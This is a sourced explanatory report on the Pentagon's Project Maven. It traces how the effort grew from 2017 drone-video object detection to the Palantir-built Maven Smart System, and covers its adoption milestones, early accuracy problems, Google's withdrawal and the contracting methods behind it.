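# Project Maven, from 2017 pilot to Maven Smart System: how fast the Pentagon adopted AI

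## What Project Maven is and how to measure the speed of its adoption

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense effort to use artificial intelligence in military intelligence and operations. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded it on 26 April 2017 as a small team to search drone video with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Its main product today is the Maven Smart System (MSS), a map-based platform that comes mainly from the data-analysis company Palantir. Military staffs use it to follow a battle, pick targets and match weapons to them. In September 2026 a senior Pentagon official said MSS had more than 100,000 users (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

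That count came nine years and five months after the founding. But the team fielded algorithms within about eight months, and MSS did not exist in 2017. How fast the Pentagon adopted AI through Maven therefore depends on which product one follows and which event one treats as adoption.

### From searching video to planning strikes

Project Maven's job in 2017 was narrow. Drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and Work wanted software to do part of the watching in the campaign against the Islamic State. In the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he told the team to label data, obtain algorithms, find the computing power to run them, and build the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. The algorithms would detect objects in the video, classify them and alert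 an analyst. According to a 2017 Department of Defense article, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, said the immediate focus was 38 classes of object. Work wrote nothing about choosing targets or assigning weapons. The software marked objects on a screen, and any action taken in response happened in other systems.

MSS now covers most of what happens next. The fullest public description is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. From their account and others, a strike planned in MSS runs roughly like this:

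1. The platform pulls many data feeds onto one live map, among them drone video, satellite images, radar and the positions of friendly forces. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the label and moves the detection into a target workflow.
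4. The software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. A user picks one.
5. The request goes to the chain of command for approval.
6. After the strike, staff watch the effects through the same feeds and store their assessment of the damage.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the version that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed in its exercises, gives the clearest account of the approval step. Public demonstrations cover it more briefly. In a March 2026 presentation, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, summed up the handling of a detection as "left click, right click, left click" and said decision-makers had previously needed eight or nine separate systems for the same work (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System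 transition*).

A person checks the detection and a person approves the strike, but these steps don't guarantee careful review. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), quotes an officer in the book who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The CSIS analysts hold that MSS can speed up targeting without a loss of rigour, but they cite no error rates, and a workflow diagram cannot show whether rigour is lost.

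Maven is also no longer used only for targeting. Stanley said in September 2026 that the department was adding logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). By then, MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems. Some users can also ask a language model questions inside the platform. A clerk tracking spare parts and an officer approving an air strike may therefore both count as Maven users.

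### Three things called Maven

The name covers an effort, a set of computer-vision models and a software platform.

In this report, "Project Maven" means the whole effort. The office that ran it was formally called the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team and reported to the Pentagon's intelligence chief. From 2022, the Pentagon divided Maven's work among several offices.

NGA Maven, the computer-vision part of Project Maven, belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the military and intelligence services. NGA trains the models that find objects in pictures and video, and supplies the detections to other systems.

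MSS is one of the systems that receive those detections. NGA Maven produces the yellow boxes, and users see and act on them in MSS. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for the MSS licences after the division, and in 2026 the Pentagon ordered CDAO to take over the platform entirely. On 13 November 2026 the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), so recent documents use a new name for the same owner.

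Officials and reporters often say "Maven" for any of these, and the dates then contradict one another. The worst confusion is over when Maven became a program of record, the Pentagon's term for an approved, permanently budgeted acquisition program. NGA announced that it had given "NGA Maven" that status effective 7 November 2023 (Defense Daily, 2023). Breaking Defense's *Now that Maven is a program of record, NGA looks at LLMs* (2023) described the same step as applying to Project Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI effort. But Probasco found in August 2024 that the Army corps' version of MSS was not a program of record, and in March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make MSS one by the end of September. A search for "Maven" and "program of record" will therefore turn up both 2023, which is right for NGA Maven, and 2026, which is right for MSS.

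Other dates vary in the same way. NGA writes on its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page that "NGA Maven was established in 2017", and in the next sentence that it received its share of the work in January 2023. Some accounts date that transfer to 2022 because NGA announced it then, but a late federal budget delayed the handover until the new year, according to C4ISRNet's *Geospatial intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI* (2023). It is also hard to tell which product each contract covers. DefenseScoop describes a May 2024 Palantir contract for MSS and reports that the Pentagon raised its maximum value to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. The CSIS analysts describe the contract that passed $1 billion in May 2025 as one for Maven, and say the Pentagon added MSS work to it only that autumn.

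### The milestones

An adoption lag is the time between two events, and it means little unless both are named. The table lists seven events that can be used as the start or end, with the kind of public evidence that exists for each.

| Milestone | What counts | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | Work signs the memo of 26 April 2017 | The memo |
| First fielding | Operational users receive the software, whether or not they go on to use it | Interviews and official statements |
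| First sustained use | A unit keeps the software in its ordinary work after the trial because it helps | Interviews with users |
| Regular use in war | Staff rely on it week after week in a live conflict, and commanders act on the output | Interviews, press reports and official statements |
| Availability in every combatant command | All 11 headquarters have working access | Contract announcements and official statements |
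| Program of record | The Pentagon formally grants the status to a named product | Memos and agency announcements |
| Share of the workforce using it | Users divided by a stated total of personnel | Counts from officials and from Palantir |

Fielding and sustained use need separate rows because measuring the lag only up to fielding would count Maven's early deployment in Somalia as a success. The team met Work's goal of putting AI in the field by the end of 2017, but Kraus recounts from Manson's book that the special operators who received it in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it.

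A combatant command is one of the 11 US military headquarters that direct operations in a region (Central Command covers the Middle East) or for a function (Transportation Command moves forces and supplies). A tool that all 11 use has spread beyond its early enthusiasts. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a contract that would extend MSS to thousands of users at five commands. By September 2026, Defense One had reported that all the commands used it. The date MSS reached all of them is hard to pin down because neither article gives the month in which the last one joined.

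Program-of-record status describes how a program is funded and managed. According to Defense Daily, such programs have a line in the president's budget that Congress oversees, and a council of senior officers has typically approved their specifications. A budget line alone does not confer the status, since Project Maven had one in the fiscal 2020 request, years before any part of it became a program of record. The status gives users some assurance that the product will still exist and be funded in a few years. In GovCon Wire's *NGA’s Project Maven Focused on ‘Building AI the Right Way’*, Rachael Martin, who directed NGA's Maven office, spoke of users who feared that an experimental tool might vanish or "leave them with a bill for sustainment". The status is a poor guide to when use began, because several combatant commands were already using MSS in real conflicts while the department was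 still carrying out Feinberg's order.

Several very different adoption times are correct for "Maven", depending on the milestone and program measured. The first fielding came about eight months after the founding. NGA Maven became a program of record six and a half years after the founding, and MSS would take nine years and five months if the Pentagon met its September 2026 deadline.

The choice of starting point can also mislead. According to Kraus, Cukor began working with Palantir and others on a dedicated display platform only in 2018, so measuring MSS adoption from April 2017 includes at least several months before there was anything to adopt. More generally, counting from the founding combines the years spent inventing the product with the years spent spreading it. A comparison with technology that arrives ready-made should therefore rely mainly on the intervals after first sustained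 use.

The workforce share depends on who is counted as part of the workforce. Active-duty troops make up less than half of the department's personnel when reservists and civilian employees are included, so the same number of users can yield a share more than twice as high if only active-duty troops are counted.

### What the public record leaves out

The Pentagon has withheld much of the information that would date these milestones precisely. In December 2018 its acting chief management officer exempted Project Maven's "infrastructure, technical, and program information" from the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which Americans can request government records. *Determination of the Chief Management Officer* (Hershman, 2018) defines program information to include timing, readiness, performance metrics, and the location and method of employment. A reporter for The Intercept (2019)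 had requested documents on Google's part in the project, and the department found 5,000 pages but released none. *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* (Poulson) reports that contract records were also removed from the federal procurement database and, as a result, from the public spending website that draws on it.

Officials have not become more open as the system has grown. When DefenseScoop asked the 11 combatant commands in 2026 how MSS's change of status might affect their use of it, most declined to answer or referred the questions to the Pentagon, which cited operational security. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November 2026 Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the MSS program, and that the office running it had removed most of its leaders from its website.

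Money is a weak measure for related reasons. Kraus describes the program's budget as classified, but that is not true of every year. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), which is unclassified, requests $221 million in research funds for fiscal 2020, with another $29 million for operations and procurement. It lists zeros for 2018 and 2019 because the money for those years was under a different budget line, so a reader who saw only this sheet could conclude that Maven cost nothing before 2020.

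The figures cited for MSS are mostly contract ceilings. The ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion runs through 2029 and is the most the Pentagon may spend under the contract, which can be far more than it has ordered or paid. A higher ceiling shows only that officials expected demand, which may not have arrived.

The published user counts do not define "user". James Mazol, the official behind the figure of 100,000, spoke of people "using Maven", which could mean everyone with an account, everyone who logged in that month, or everyone who relies on it daily. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that since 1 October 2026 the Marine Corps has told its units to give all authorised personnel their own accounts. The distinction will soon matter more, because such an order can raise the number of accounts even if no more people use the system. The CSIS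 estimate of roughly 80,000 users is an extrapolation from a report of more than 20,000 users in May 2025, using Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months.

Many of these accounts also rely on people involved in the program. Much of the detailed history comes from Manson's book, which is based on hundreds of interviews. Kraus admires it but wonders whether some of those involved gave Manson a curated view. The CSIS analysts also draw on the book and on unpublished Palantir documents, so their agreement with Manson is often not independent. Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on MSS, but did not name them and deliberately left out details of the system. Stanley runs the office responsible for the platform. One former senior defense official called the March demonstration an "extended Palantir commercial".

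Most of these people gain if Maven looks like a success, so their dates deserve more trust than their claims about performance. Readers can often check a date against a memo or a contract notice, but they usually cannot check a claimed gain in speed. The failures in Manson's account also deserve weight, because people with a stake in the program had little to gain from disclosing that its early detections were wrong more than half the time.

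## 2017: From founding memo to first algorithms in the field

Project Maven began with complaints that nobody was watching drone video. In 2016 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, visited Baghdad, saw footage from small drones, and asked who was analysing it, but no one was. Richard Shultz, a professor at Tufts University, and General Richard Clarke, then commander of US Special Operations Command, describe the visit in *Big Data at War*, an August 2020 essay for the Modern War Institute. They cite an estimate that Central Command could collect about 700,000 hours of drone video in 2017, or eighty years' worth.

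The Pentagon could not hire enough analysts to review all its drone footage. Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's director, told a 2017 conference that adding 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible on the budgets of the time. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December, Allen (2017) described teams of analysts who worked around the clock and still got through only a fraction of what one drone recorded.

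### The demonstration and the memo

In October 2016 the Pentagon's intelligence office set up a working group to look for ways to automate the job. Its members visited AI companies and within about two months recommended adapting commercial computer vision. Work asked for a demonstration. As Kraus recounts from Manson's book, a colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen each time a specific object appeared. The demonstration persuaded Work to ask for a formal proposal, which he had by mid-February 2017.

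The demonstration showed that existing software could find an object in drone video. It did not test whether the software would run on the military's own systems or work in terrain the model had not been trained on, and both became serious problems within the year.

Drone video was a cautious choice for a first project. Allen wrote that experts in industry and academia had advised the department to start with a narrow task that had plenty of data, put no lives at stake and could tolerate occasional failures. But Manson told The Wire China that the founders she interviewed always had targeting in mind, although for several years the word did not come up even in internal discussions.

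Work signed the memo on 26 April 2017. (Shultz and Clarke give 20 May as the start, but the Department of Defense memo has the earlier date.) The memo covered video from both small tactical drones and medium-altitude ones. The team had to label data, find computing power, and integrate its algorithms with programs of record in 90-day sprints, which are short, fixed periods of work that end with something users can try. The team borrowed this practice from Silicon Valley. Because of the order to integrate, Maven would at first have no screen of its own, and its detections had to appear inside systems that other offices had bought years earlier for other purposes.

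Work also gave the team unusual access, having it report directly to him with monthly updates. The first was due on 1 May, which Breaking Defense noted at the time was only five days after he signed the memo, including a weekend. A steering group drawn from the armed services, the Joint Staff and the Pentagon's lawyers oversaw the team. Work also told the small office to consolidate the existing AI projects across defense intelligence.

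Maven started with six people, none of them an expert in AI or computer science. Allen put the project's cost at about $70 million. Since the staff could not write the algorithms themselves, their first job was to find partners. A Pentagon unit set up to work with technology companies helped them recruit several, including Google. More than 100 companies attended Maven's industry day in Maryland on 24 October, by which time the team was on track to deliver by the end of the year (Pellerin, 2017, *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*).

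In a normal Pentagon purchase, one organisation defines the requirement, another develops the technology, and others produce and deploy it, each finishing before the next begins. Maven ran the labelling, computing, algorithm work and user feedback in parallel, so early, unfinished versions reached users while the training data was still incomplete. This was probably the main reason Maven could deliver by the end of the year.

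### Labelled images and computing power

Object detectors of the kind Maven used are neural networks, programs whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values. To train one, engineers give it an image in which a person has drawn a box around each object and named it. The network produces its own boxes and names. The training software measures how far these differ from the person's, adjusts the values slightly to reduce the difference, and moves on to the next image. Training therefore requires images that people have labeled, and almost none of the Pentagon's enormous store of video had been labeled.

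The labelled images also have to resemble the images the detector will process in use. A truck looks very different from directly above than it does at a slant through dust. Allen listed altitude, resolution, viewing angle and the density of objects among the conditions that the training set had to cover. Some of Maven's models had first been trained to recognise the tiers of wedding cakes, bridal veils and grooms' suits, Manson said in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026).

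By December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 images, an average of about 4,000 for each of the project's first 38 classes of object. The actual numbers surely varied by class, because one image can show several classes and cars are more common than most things a military analyst looks for. The team hoped to have one million images by the end of January 2018. When Allen's article appeared on 21 December, the team had about six weeks to label some 850,000 more, or roughly 20,000 a day.

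Even getting the video was slow. The team had access to several years of old footage, but it was stored in cupboards and did not work with current systems, Manson told The Wire China. Newer footage was in separate repositories at different levels of classification, and a system with access to one could not read the others. To get around this, Maven's engineers bought hard drives that held several terabytes each and mailed them to operational units, which copied their best data and sent the drives to Special Operations Command's headquarters in Tampa, Florida. Staff there moved the files to a repository, picked out the useful parts and moved them to a second platform for labelling. Then they copied everything back to portable drives for the laboratory developing the algorithm. Shultz and Clarke write that fifty or more drives were in circulation at any time and that every step needed a person.

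Accounts of the labelling differ. According to Manson, the team first used volunteers from the armed services, whose work was poor and inconsistent. Some got so frustrated that they scrawled expletives on the images. Maven then turned to commercial labelling firms, with mixed results. But Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, Maven's deputy chief, said in May 2018 that some of the best labellers were airmen waiting for their security clearances (C4ISRNet, *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project*, 2018). Manson and Floyd may both be right about different groups, but Floyd was speaking publicly for the project and had little reason to mention the volunteers' frustration.

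Training also needs a lot of computing power, because the software repeats the same adjustment over the whole set of images many times. Graphics processors suit the work because they carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. The Pentagon had spent years and billions of dollars moving to cloud computing, but had designed none of that infrastructure for training AI. Allen reports that Maven had to build its own clusters of graphics processors.

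The code was a comparatively small part of the job. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Cukor described an algorithm as about 75 lines of Python inside a larger container of software and hardware. He said there was no "black box" the government could buy, and that the department's rapid acquisition powers gave the team about 36 months to work out how to combine the parts.

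### The first trial

The first algorithms went into live operations in early December 2017, less than eight months after the memo and about six months after Congress provided the money, so published accounts give both figures. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), based largely on an interview with Shanahan, is the most detailed account from the time. The software ran on the computers that received video from the ScanEagle, a small drone, and drew boxes around people, vehicles and buildings for analysts supporting special operations forces. The team, by then 12 people, had connected the software to a Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur, which was supposed to turn a position on the screen into coordinates on a map.

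A few days into the trial, the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time. After just over a week and several updates, accuracy had risen to around 80%. Shanahan attributed the weak start to training video shot elsewhere; the trial location had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that had not appeared in some of the footage.

Floyd later explained that updates began with a button in the interface marked "train AI". An analyst who saw the software label a palm tree as a person, for example, could press it, and the system saved the frames just before and after the mistake. The team took those frames out of the theatre and relabelled them, a developer retrained the algorithm, and the new version went back to the field. Floyd said the whole process could take a day or less, much faster than the team had expected.

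The location is slightly unclear. Government Executive reported that the trial took place at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, with six revisions in about eight days. Floyd said that the first algorithm went to Africa Command, whose staff retrained it six times in five days. Manson names Baledogle, a base in Somalia, which is in Africa Command's region. The matching number of revisions suggests that all three describe the same deployment and that the December report obscured the location. If so, operators in Somalia unplugged the same algorithm that officials credited with 80% accuracy.

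### Somalia

The team started in Somalia because the armed services had resisted the project and one team member knew a commander there. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that a failure in Somalia would also upset fewer people than one elsewhere. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, describes Cukor's push to put minimally tested systems into live wars as one of his most controversial decisions. Cukor argued that AI would improve, and that troops would learn to trust it, only if they used it before it was reliable.

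The software fitted badly with the operators' older systems, which lacked cloud computing. The team was also trying to install it under heavy cybersecurity requirements and internal checks. Cukor told staff not to break the law but was less concerned about breaking policy. The installation still worked poorly, and the operators' more immediate complaint was that the boxes flickered.

Video is a series of still frames, and the detector examined each one separately, which could make the boxes it produced flicker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone films at 30 frames per second as a man crosses a field. For each frame the detector produces a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software draws a box around the man when the score is at least 0.80. As his arms move and the light changes, the scores in five successive frames are 0.84, 0.79, 0.82, 0.77 and 0.85. The box vanishes and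 reappears twice within a sixth of a second, although the score never falls below 0.77.

If he passes the threshold in 80% of frames, and each frame is independent of the last, the chance that two neighbouring frames differ is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. The box then switches on or off nearly ten times a second. Even at 95%, it would switch about three times a second. Real neighbouring frames look alike, so they are not independent. Misses tend to come in runs, and the box blinks less often but stays off longer.

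Lowering the threshold to 0.20 would hold the box steady on the man, but it would also put boxes on every rock and bush that scored above 0.20. By May 2018 Floyd was describing a slider that let users set the threshold themselves. Some wanted to see only detections with a confidence of 80% or more, while others might go down to 20% to catch things that people would miss. The usual remedy for flicker is a tracker, which links detections from frame to frame and keeps the box in place through short gaps. Shanahan had told Government Executive that Maven's software did track objects after classifying them. But according to Shultz and Clarke, operators were still asking for tracking, and the software also could not reliably place detections on a map in the startup phase.

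The detector in Somalia also marked far too many objects. Early Maven algorithms mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, and one identified a cloud as a school bus. For an analyst following a suspect on a live feed, a screen full of blinking, often mistaken boxes was worse than one with no boxes. The operators disconnected the software.

Maven responded by sending a contractor who understood the work of drone video analysts. The contractor joined them, in effect as free labour, then coaxed them into trying the algorithms again and adjusting how they used them. Some of the questions were about how to mark objects on the screen. A hollow box left the object visible, but a filled shape could hide whatever a man was carrying on his shoulder, possibly a weapon.

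At first, even the person sent to sell the project expected it to fail. Opinion began to shift during a live raid, when an algorithm marked someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Manson told Texas Public Radio about another occasion, when US forces were about to strike as a farmer walked across the field. She did not give a place or date. The algorithm picked out the farmer very quickly, while people took about 40 seconds to notice. US forces called off the strike in time, but Manson did not say whether the algorithm prompted the decision.

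These are single incidents chosen for being memorable, so they cannot show how often the software helped. They do explain why operators might keep a tool that was usually wrong, since an analyst can dismiss a false box at a glance but missing a hidden gunman can get someone killed. That reasoning holds only while the false boxes are few enough for analysts to keep looking at them, and in Somalia there were too many at first.

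### How accurate the early detections were

The published accuracy figures seem to conflict. Government Executive reported an improvement from 60% to about 80% in December 2017. Modern War Institute puts early accuracy at around 50%, with many false detections and particular trouble telling men, women and children apart. Kraus, following Manson, writes that more than half of the detections were wrong even after the episode in the bushes.

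Part of the gap may come from the word "accuracy", which none of them defines. It could mean the share of real objects that the software finds, or the share of its boxes that are correct. To use invented numbers again, suppose a stretch of video contains 100 vehicles, and the detector finds 80 of them but also draws 100 boxes around other things. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but only 80 of its 180 boxes, or 44%, are correct. An official could truthfully report the first percentage while an operator complained about the second. The measurements may also come from different sites and months, and a model retrained on a few days of local footage can do well at that site and badly at the next.

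According to The Wire China, the team struggled to test its algorithms partly because nobody had measured how accurate human analysts were at the same task. Without that baseline, even if an accuracy figure of 50% or 80% was correct, the team could not tell whether the software was better or worse than the analysts it was meant to help.

### Praise, disconnection and what counts as adoption

In a December 2017 article, Allen wrote that Maven's technologies were "getting strong praise from their military intelligence users" and called the project's success "frankly incredible". But in an account published more than eight years later, Manson reports that operators in the same first deployment, or one very close to it, gave up on the software.

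The two accounts can be partly reconciled. Allen wrote within about three weeks of the fielding, perhaps before news of the disappointment had reached Washington. Analysts had also been commenting on trial versions during development, and he may have been reporting the views of people who liked a prototype in an office but had not relied on it during a raid. He did not name the users who praised it or say how much they used it.

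Where the accounts conflict, Manson's is stronger because it was written later, with years of hindsight. Shultz and Clarke also support its main point, even though Clarke had good reason to present the project favorably, since his command was Maven's first customer. They write that the first units to receive the tools, from naval special warfare, were not immediately impressed by the algorithms' performance but could see their potential. That interest could easily have been reported as praise for the tools themselves.

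Allen was right about delivery. A team that started with six people met Work's deadline, which was very fast by Pentagon standards. But the team could deliver the software by itself, whereas adoption depended on operators who were free to turn it off. When Floyd spoke in May 2018, Maven had reached as many as six locations in Africa and the Middle East, but that count also measures delivery rather than whether analysts kept the software on.

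By Cukor's own theory, rejection in the field was useful. The operators in Somalia exposed problems that laboratory tests had missed, and the team learned that better algorithms would not be enough without a better way to display their output. The start of testing under real conditions can therefore reasonably be dated to December 2017. Sustained use came later, but nobody has dated it precisely. Shultz and Clarke write that the team and its special operations partners had been working since the spring of 2018 to overcome these early problems. That would put steady use at least a year after the founding, and Manson told Hendrix that the software remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

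## 2018 to 2020: Google's withdrawal, flexible contracts and the choice of Palantir

Maven's software reached more than 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, according to Kraus. Floyd had counted at most six locations in May. If the two figures measure the same thing, the number grew about tenfold in roughly seven months. The software, once used only for drone video, was also processing photographs, text, and footage from security cameras and blimps. Manson told Hendrix that the text work included translating captured enemy material.

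Many of the intended users remained reluctant. Maven still had no interface of its own, so the team had to fit its software to one existing program after another. Users got extra boxes on a familiar screen but no new way to act on them.

Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead US forces in a war with China, was especially hard to convince. This surprised Manson, because Work had backed AI largely out of concern about China. She told The Wire China that the reasons may have had little to do with AI. The command already had programs and contractors, and Maven was not the only effort to combine military data on one map. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor met controversy and resistance for the first five years and thought it would take twenty to remake the military around AI.

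### What Google supplied and why it left

During this expansion Maven lost Google, its best-known supplier. Cukor considered Google "the global A team", Manson told Hendrix. He first wanted DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, but could not get a reply. He then tried Google Brain, another Google research group, also without progress. He ended up with Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power, which was looking for customers.

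Google Cloud was supposed to provide computer-vision algorithms to find and classify objects in drone video. It was also supposed to build an interface that Manson describes as "a kind of Google Earth for war", a digital map showing each detection at its coordinates along with other intelligence about it.

Google described its role more modestly. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly cancels an Xnor.ai Pentagon contract for military drone work*, the company supplied programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its software library for building neural networks, and pointed out that these were open source, so anyone could use them. But TensorFlow can't be used to detect objects such as trucks until someone trains a model with it, and Kraus writes that Google's own algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan. Google therefore seems to have contributed much more than free software.

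The contract began in late 2017, but few people outside the project knew of it until The Intercept and Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. According to The Intercept (2019), several employees then resigned, and thousands signed a petition calling on Google to cancel the contract and swear off "warfare technology". It also reports that managers told staff the project was worth only $9 million, but leaks then showed senior executives hoped it could grow to $250 million a year and lead to other defense work.

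On 1 June 2018, about three months after the disclosure, Google announced that it would let the contract expire in March 2019. It also published AI principles that included a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Google dropped that promise less than seven years later.

Google kept working on Maven until its contract ended, nine months after it announced that it would not renew, though accounts of the episode often say it walked out. Manson made this distinction too in an interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), describes Google as a company that "didn't exactly drop out" but did not renew, which made it clear to Cukor that Google would never build his map.

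### Who kept the algorithms running

Maven continued to use Google's algorithms after March 2019. That month Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, without Google's specialised AI services. Walker did not name the company but said that Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved it, The Intercept reported.

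The company that kept Google's algorithms going was probably Xnor.ai, a small startup that Manson named to The Wire China. Xnor.ai specialised in computer vision that needs very little power. According to GeekWire, it had built a chip that could detect people while running for decades on a coin-sized battery. Apple bought the company in early 2020 for about $200 million. GeekWire wrote that Apple almost certainly wanted to put this technology into phones and other mobile devices.

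After buying Xnor.ai, Apple ended the startup's work for the Pentagon. The Information first reported this in *Apple Ends AI Startup's Work on 'Project Maven' After Acquisition*, relying on one unnamed source. Apple would not discuss the purchase. Manson's later account is consistent with the report.

Google's algorithms had lost their maintainer twice in about a year. Maven evidently had the right to keep using them, but it relied on outside engineers for the regular retraining that kept the detectors accurate. The second loss happened because a consumer electronics company bought Xnor.ai and had no interest in its military customer, not because the startup's staff protested.

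### How much time the withdrawal cost

A member of the Maven team later blamed resistance at Google for the deaths of ten civilians in a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Maven played no part in the strike. Kraus quotes a LinkedIn post in which the team member wrote that the ten "would have been alive" if the resistance had not delayed the effort to put AI on drone feeds.

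This claim assumes that Maven's software would have been running on that drone's video, that it would have detected people the crew had missed, and that someone would have acted on the detection in time. Nobody has shown any of these. Detecting a person also does not establish whether that person is a militant, and Maven's early detections were unreliable. Better software might have prevented the strike, but the post does not show that Google's departure was why such software was missing.

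Kraus leans towards the opposite view, that the withdrawal changed little. Google's algorithms ended up in Afghanistan despite the outcry, and Microsoft and Amazon were willing to replace the company. The number of sites also grew fastest in the year of the protest. So the delay to object detection was probably small, at least until Apple's purchase removed the replacement.

Google's withdrawal more plausibly delayed the interface, though not by long. Cukor had hoped since late 2017 that Google would provide it, knew by June 2018 that it would not, and turned to Palantir and others that same year. Even if all of Google's work on the map was wasted, Maven lost well under a year. Manson told The Wire China that Cukor never got the team he wanted at Google, so Google might not have delivered a good map on time anyway, and the delay may have been shorter.

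The protest also led technology companies to separate their government work from the rest of the business and staff it with veterans, who were comfortable with defense contracts. Employees who objected could work elsewhere in the company. Google has since returned to military work, and protests have continued. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) reported in October that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, the laboratory that had not answered Cukor, had resigned over Google's current military contracts.

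### How Maven bought software

Maven could continue after Google left partly because its contracts made suppliers easy to replace. Normally, companies bid to meet an office's detailed requirements, and if the office later wants something different, it has to change the contract or hold another competition. This works for ammunition, which the buyer can describe exactly in advance. In 2018 nobody could describe a good drone-video detector that precisely, because nobody knew how well one could work.

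Cukor attributed his acquisition strategy to his earlier experience overseeing acquisition officers at Marine Corps Systems Command, which buys the Marines' equipment. Probasco's interviewees often named that strategy as the reason the program could experiment quickly.

The main contracting instrument was a broad agency announcement from the Army Research Laboratory, which accounted for 70% of the funding. In such an announcement, an agency describes the problems it wants to solve and invites companies to propose solutions. Reviewers judge each proposal on its merits, so companies can offer different products. Maven could therefore start before settling its requirements. It could set a goal, such as finding a certain kind of vehicle at a certain distance, and leave the method to the supplier.

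Maven also used other transaction agreements, a kind of contract that Congress has exempted from most procurement regulations. Those regulations require, among other things, special accounting and certifications. Established defense companies already have staff to handle these requirements, but a young software company usually doesn't and may decide that a small contract isn't worth the cost. Other transactions let Maven deal with such companies on terms closer to a normal commercial agreement. For some research, the team used other types of agreement that let government laboratories and companies work together.

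Neither instrument would have been enough if the government had needed to sign a new contract with every startup. Maven left most of that work to ECS Federal, a defense contractor that served as integrator, the company responsible for finding the other suppliers and making their products work together. From Probasco's account, adding a new algorithm went roughly like this:

1. Maven and the military users set a goal for the next 90-day cycle.
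2. ECS looked for companies that could meet it and signed a subcontract with one or more of them. Because this was an agreement between two companies, the government did not need to run a new competition.
3. The new company got access to data and tools through the Secure Unclassified Network, which ECS had originally built for sharing information in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. The company could start there without first joining the military's own networks.
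4. Another firm, MORSE Corporation, tested the product. MORSE had its own contract with the government, so ECS was not the only judge of its subcontractors' work.
5. After seeing the results and hearing from users, ECS kept the company, gave it a new task or dropped it.

Maven sometimes gave the same task to several suppliers. At various times it had two developers working on the user interface, two cloud computing providers and several makers of computer-vision algorithms. In an ordinary purchase, officials choose between written proposals and then depend on the winner. Maven paid more than once for the same job, but it could compare working software and still had a supplier if one failed or left.

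Probasco confirmed that at least 21 companies took part between 2018 and 2023, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. They included Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, IBM and Raytheon, along with small AI companies such as Clarifai and CrowdAI. Just under half of the companies she identified had fewer than 500 employees.

These methods also created problems for the suppliers. Most of the money was temporary research funding, and suppliers had no experienced program office to deal with. Some companies started work before they had a signed contract, and others took part at a loss because they thought the project was important or wanted to improve their technology. Large companies could afford this more easily than startups, which the contracts made it simple to bring in but which might not have had enough money to stay.

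### The Inspector General's evaluation

The speed of these contracts raised questions inside the Pentagon, and its internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reviewed them from October 2020 to October 2021. The office's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) covers four contracts and one cooperative agreement that Maven and the Army awarded between September 2018 and February 2020. Three contracts went to ECS Federal and one to MORSE. The cooperative agreement, a form of research funding, went to Carnegie Mellon University and other academic institutions.

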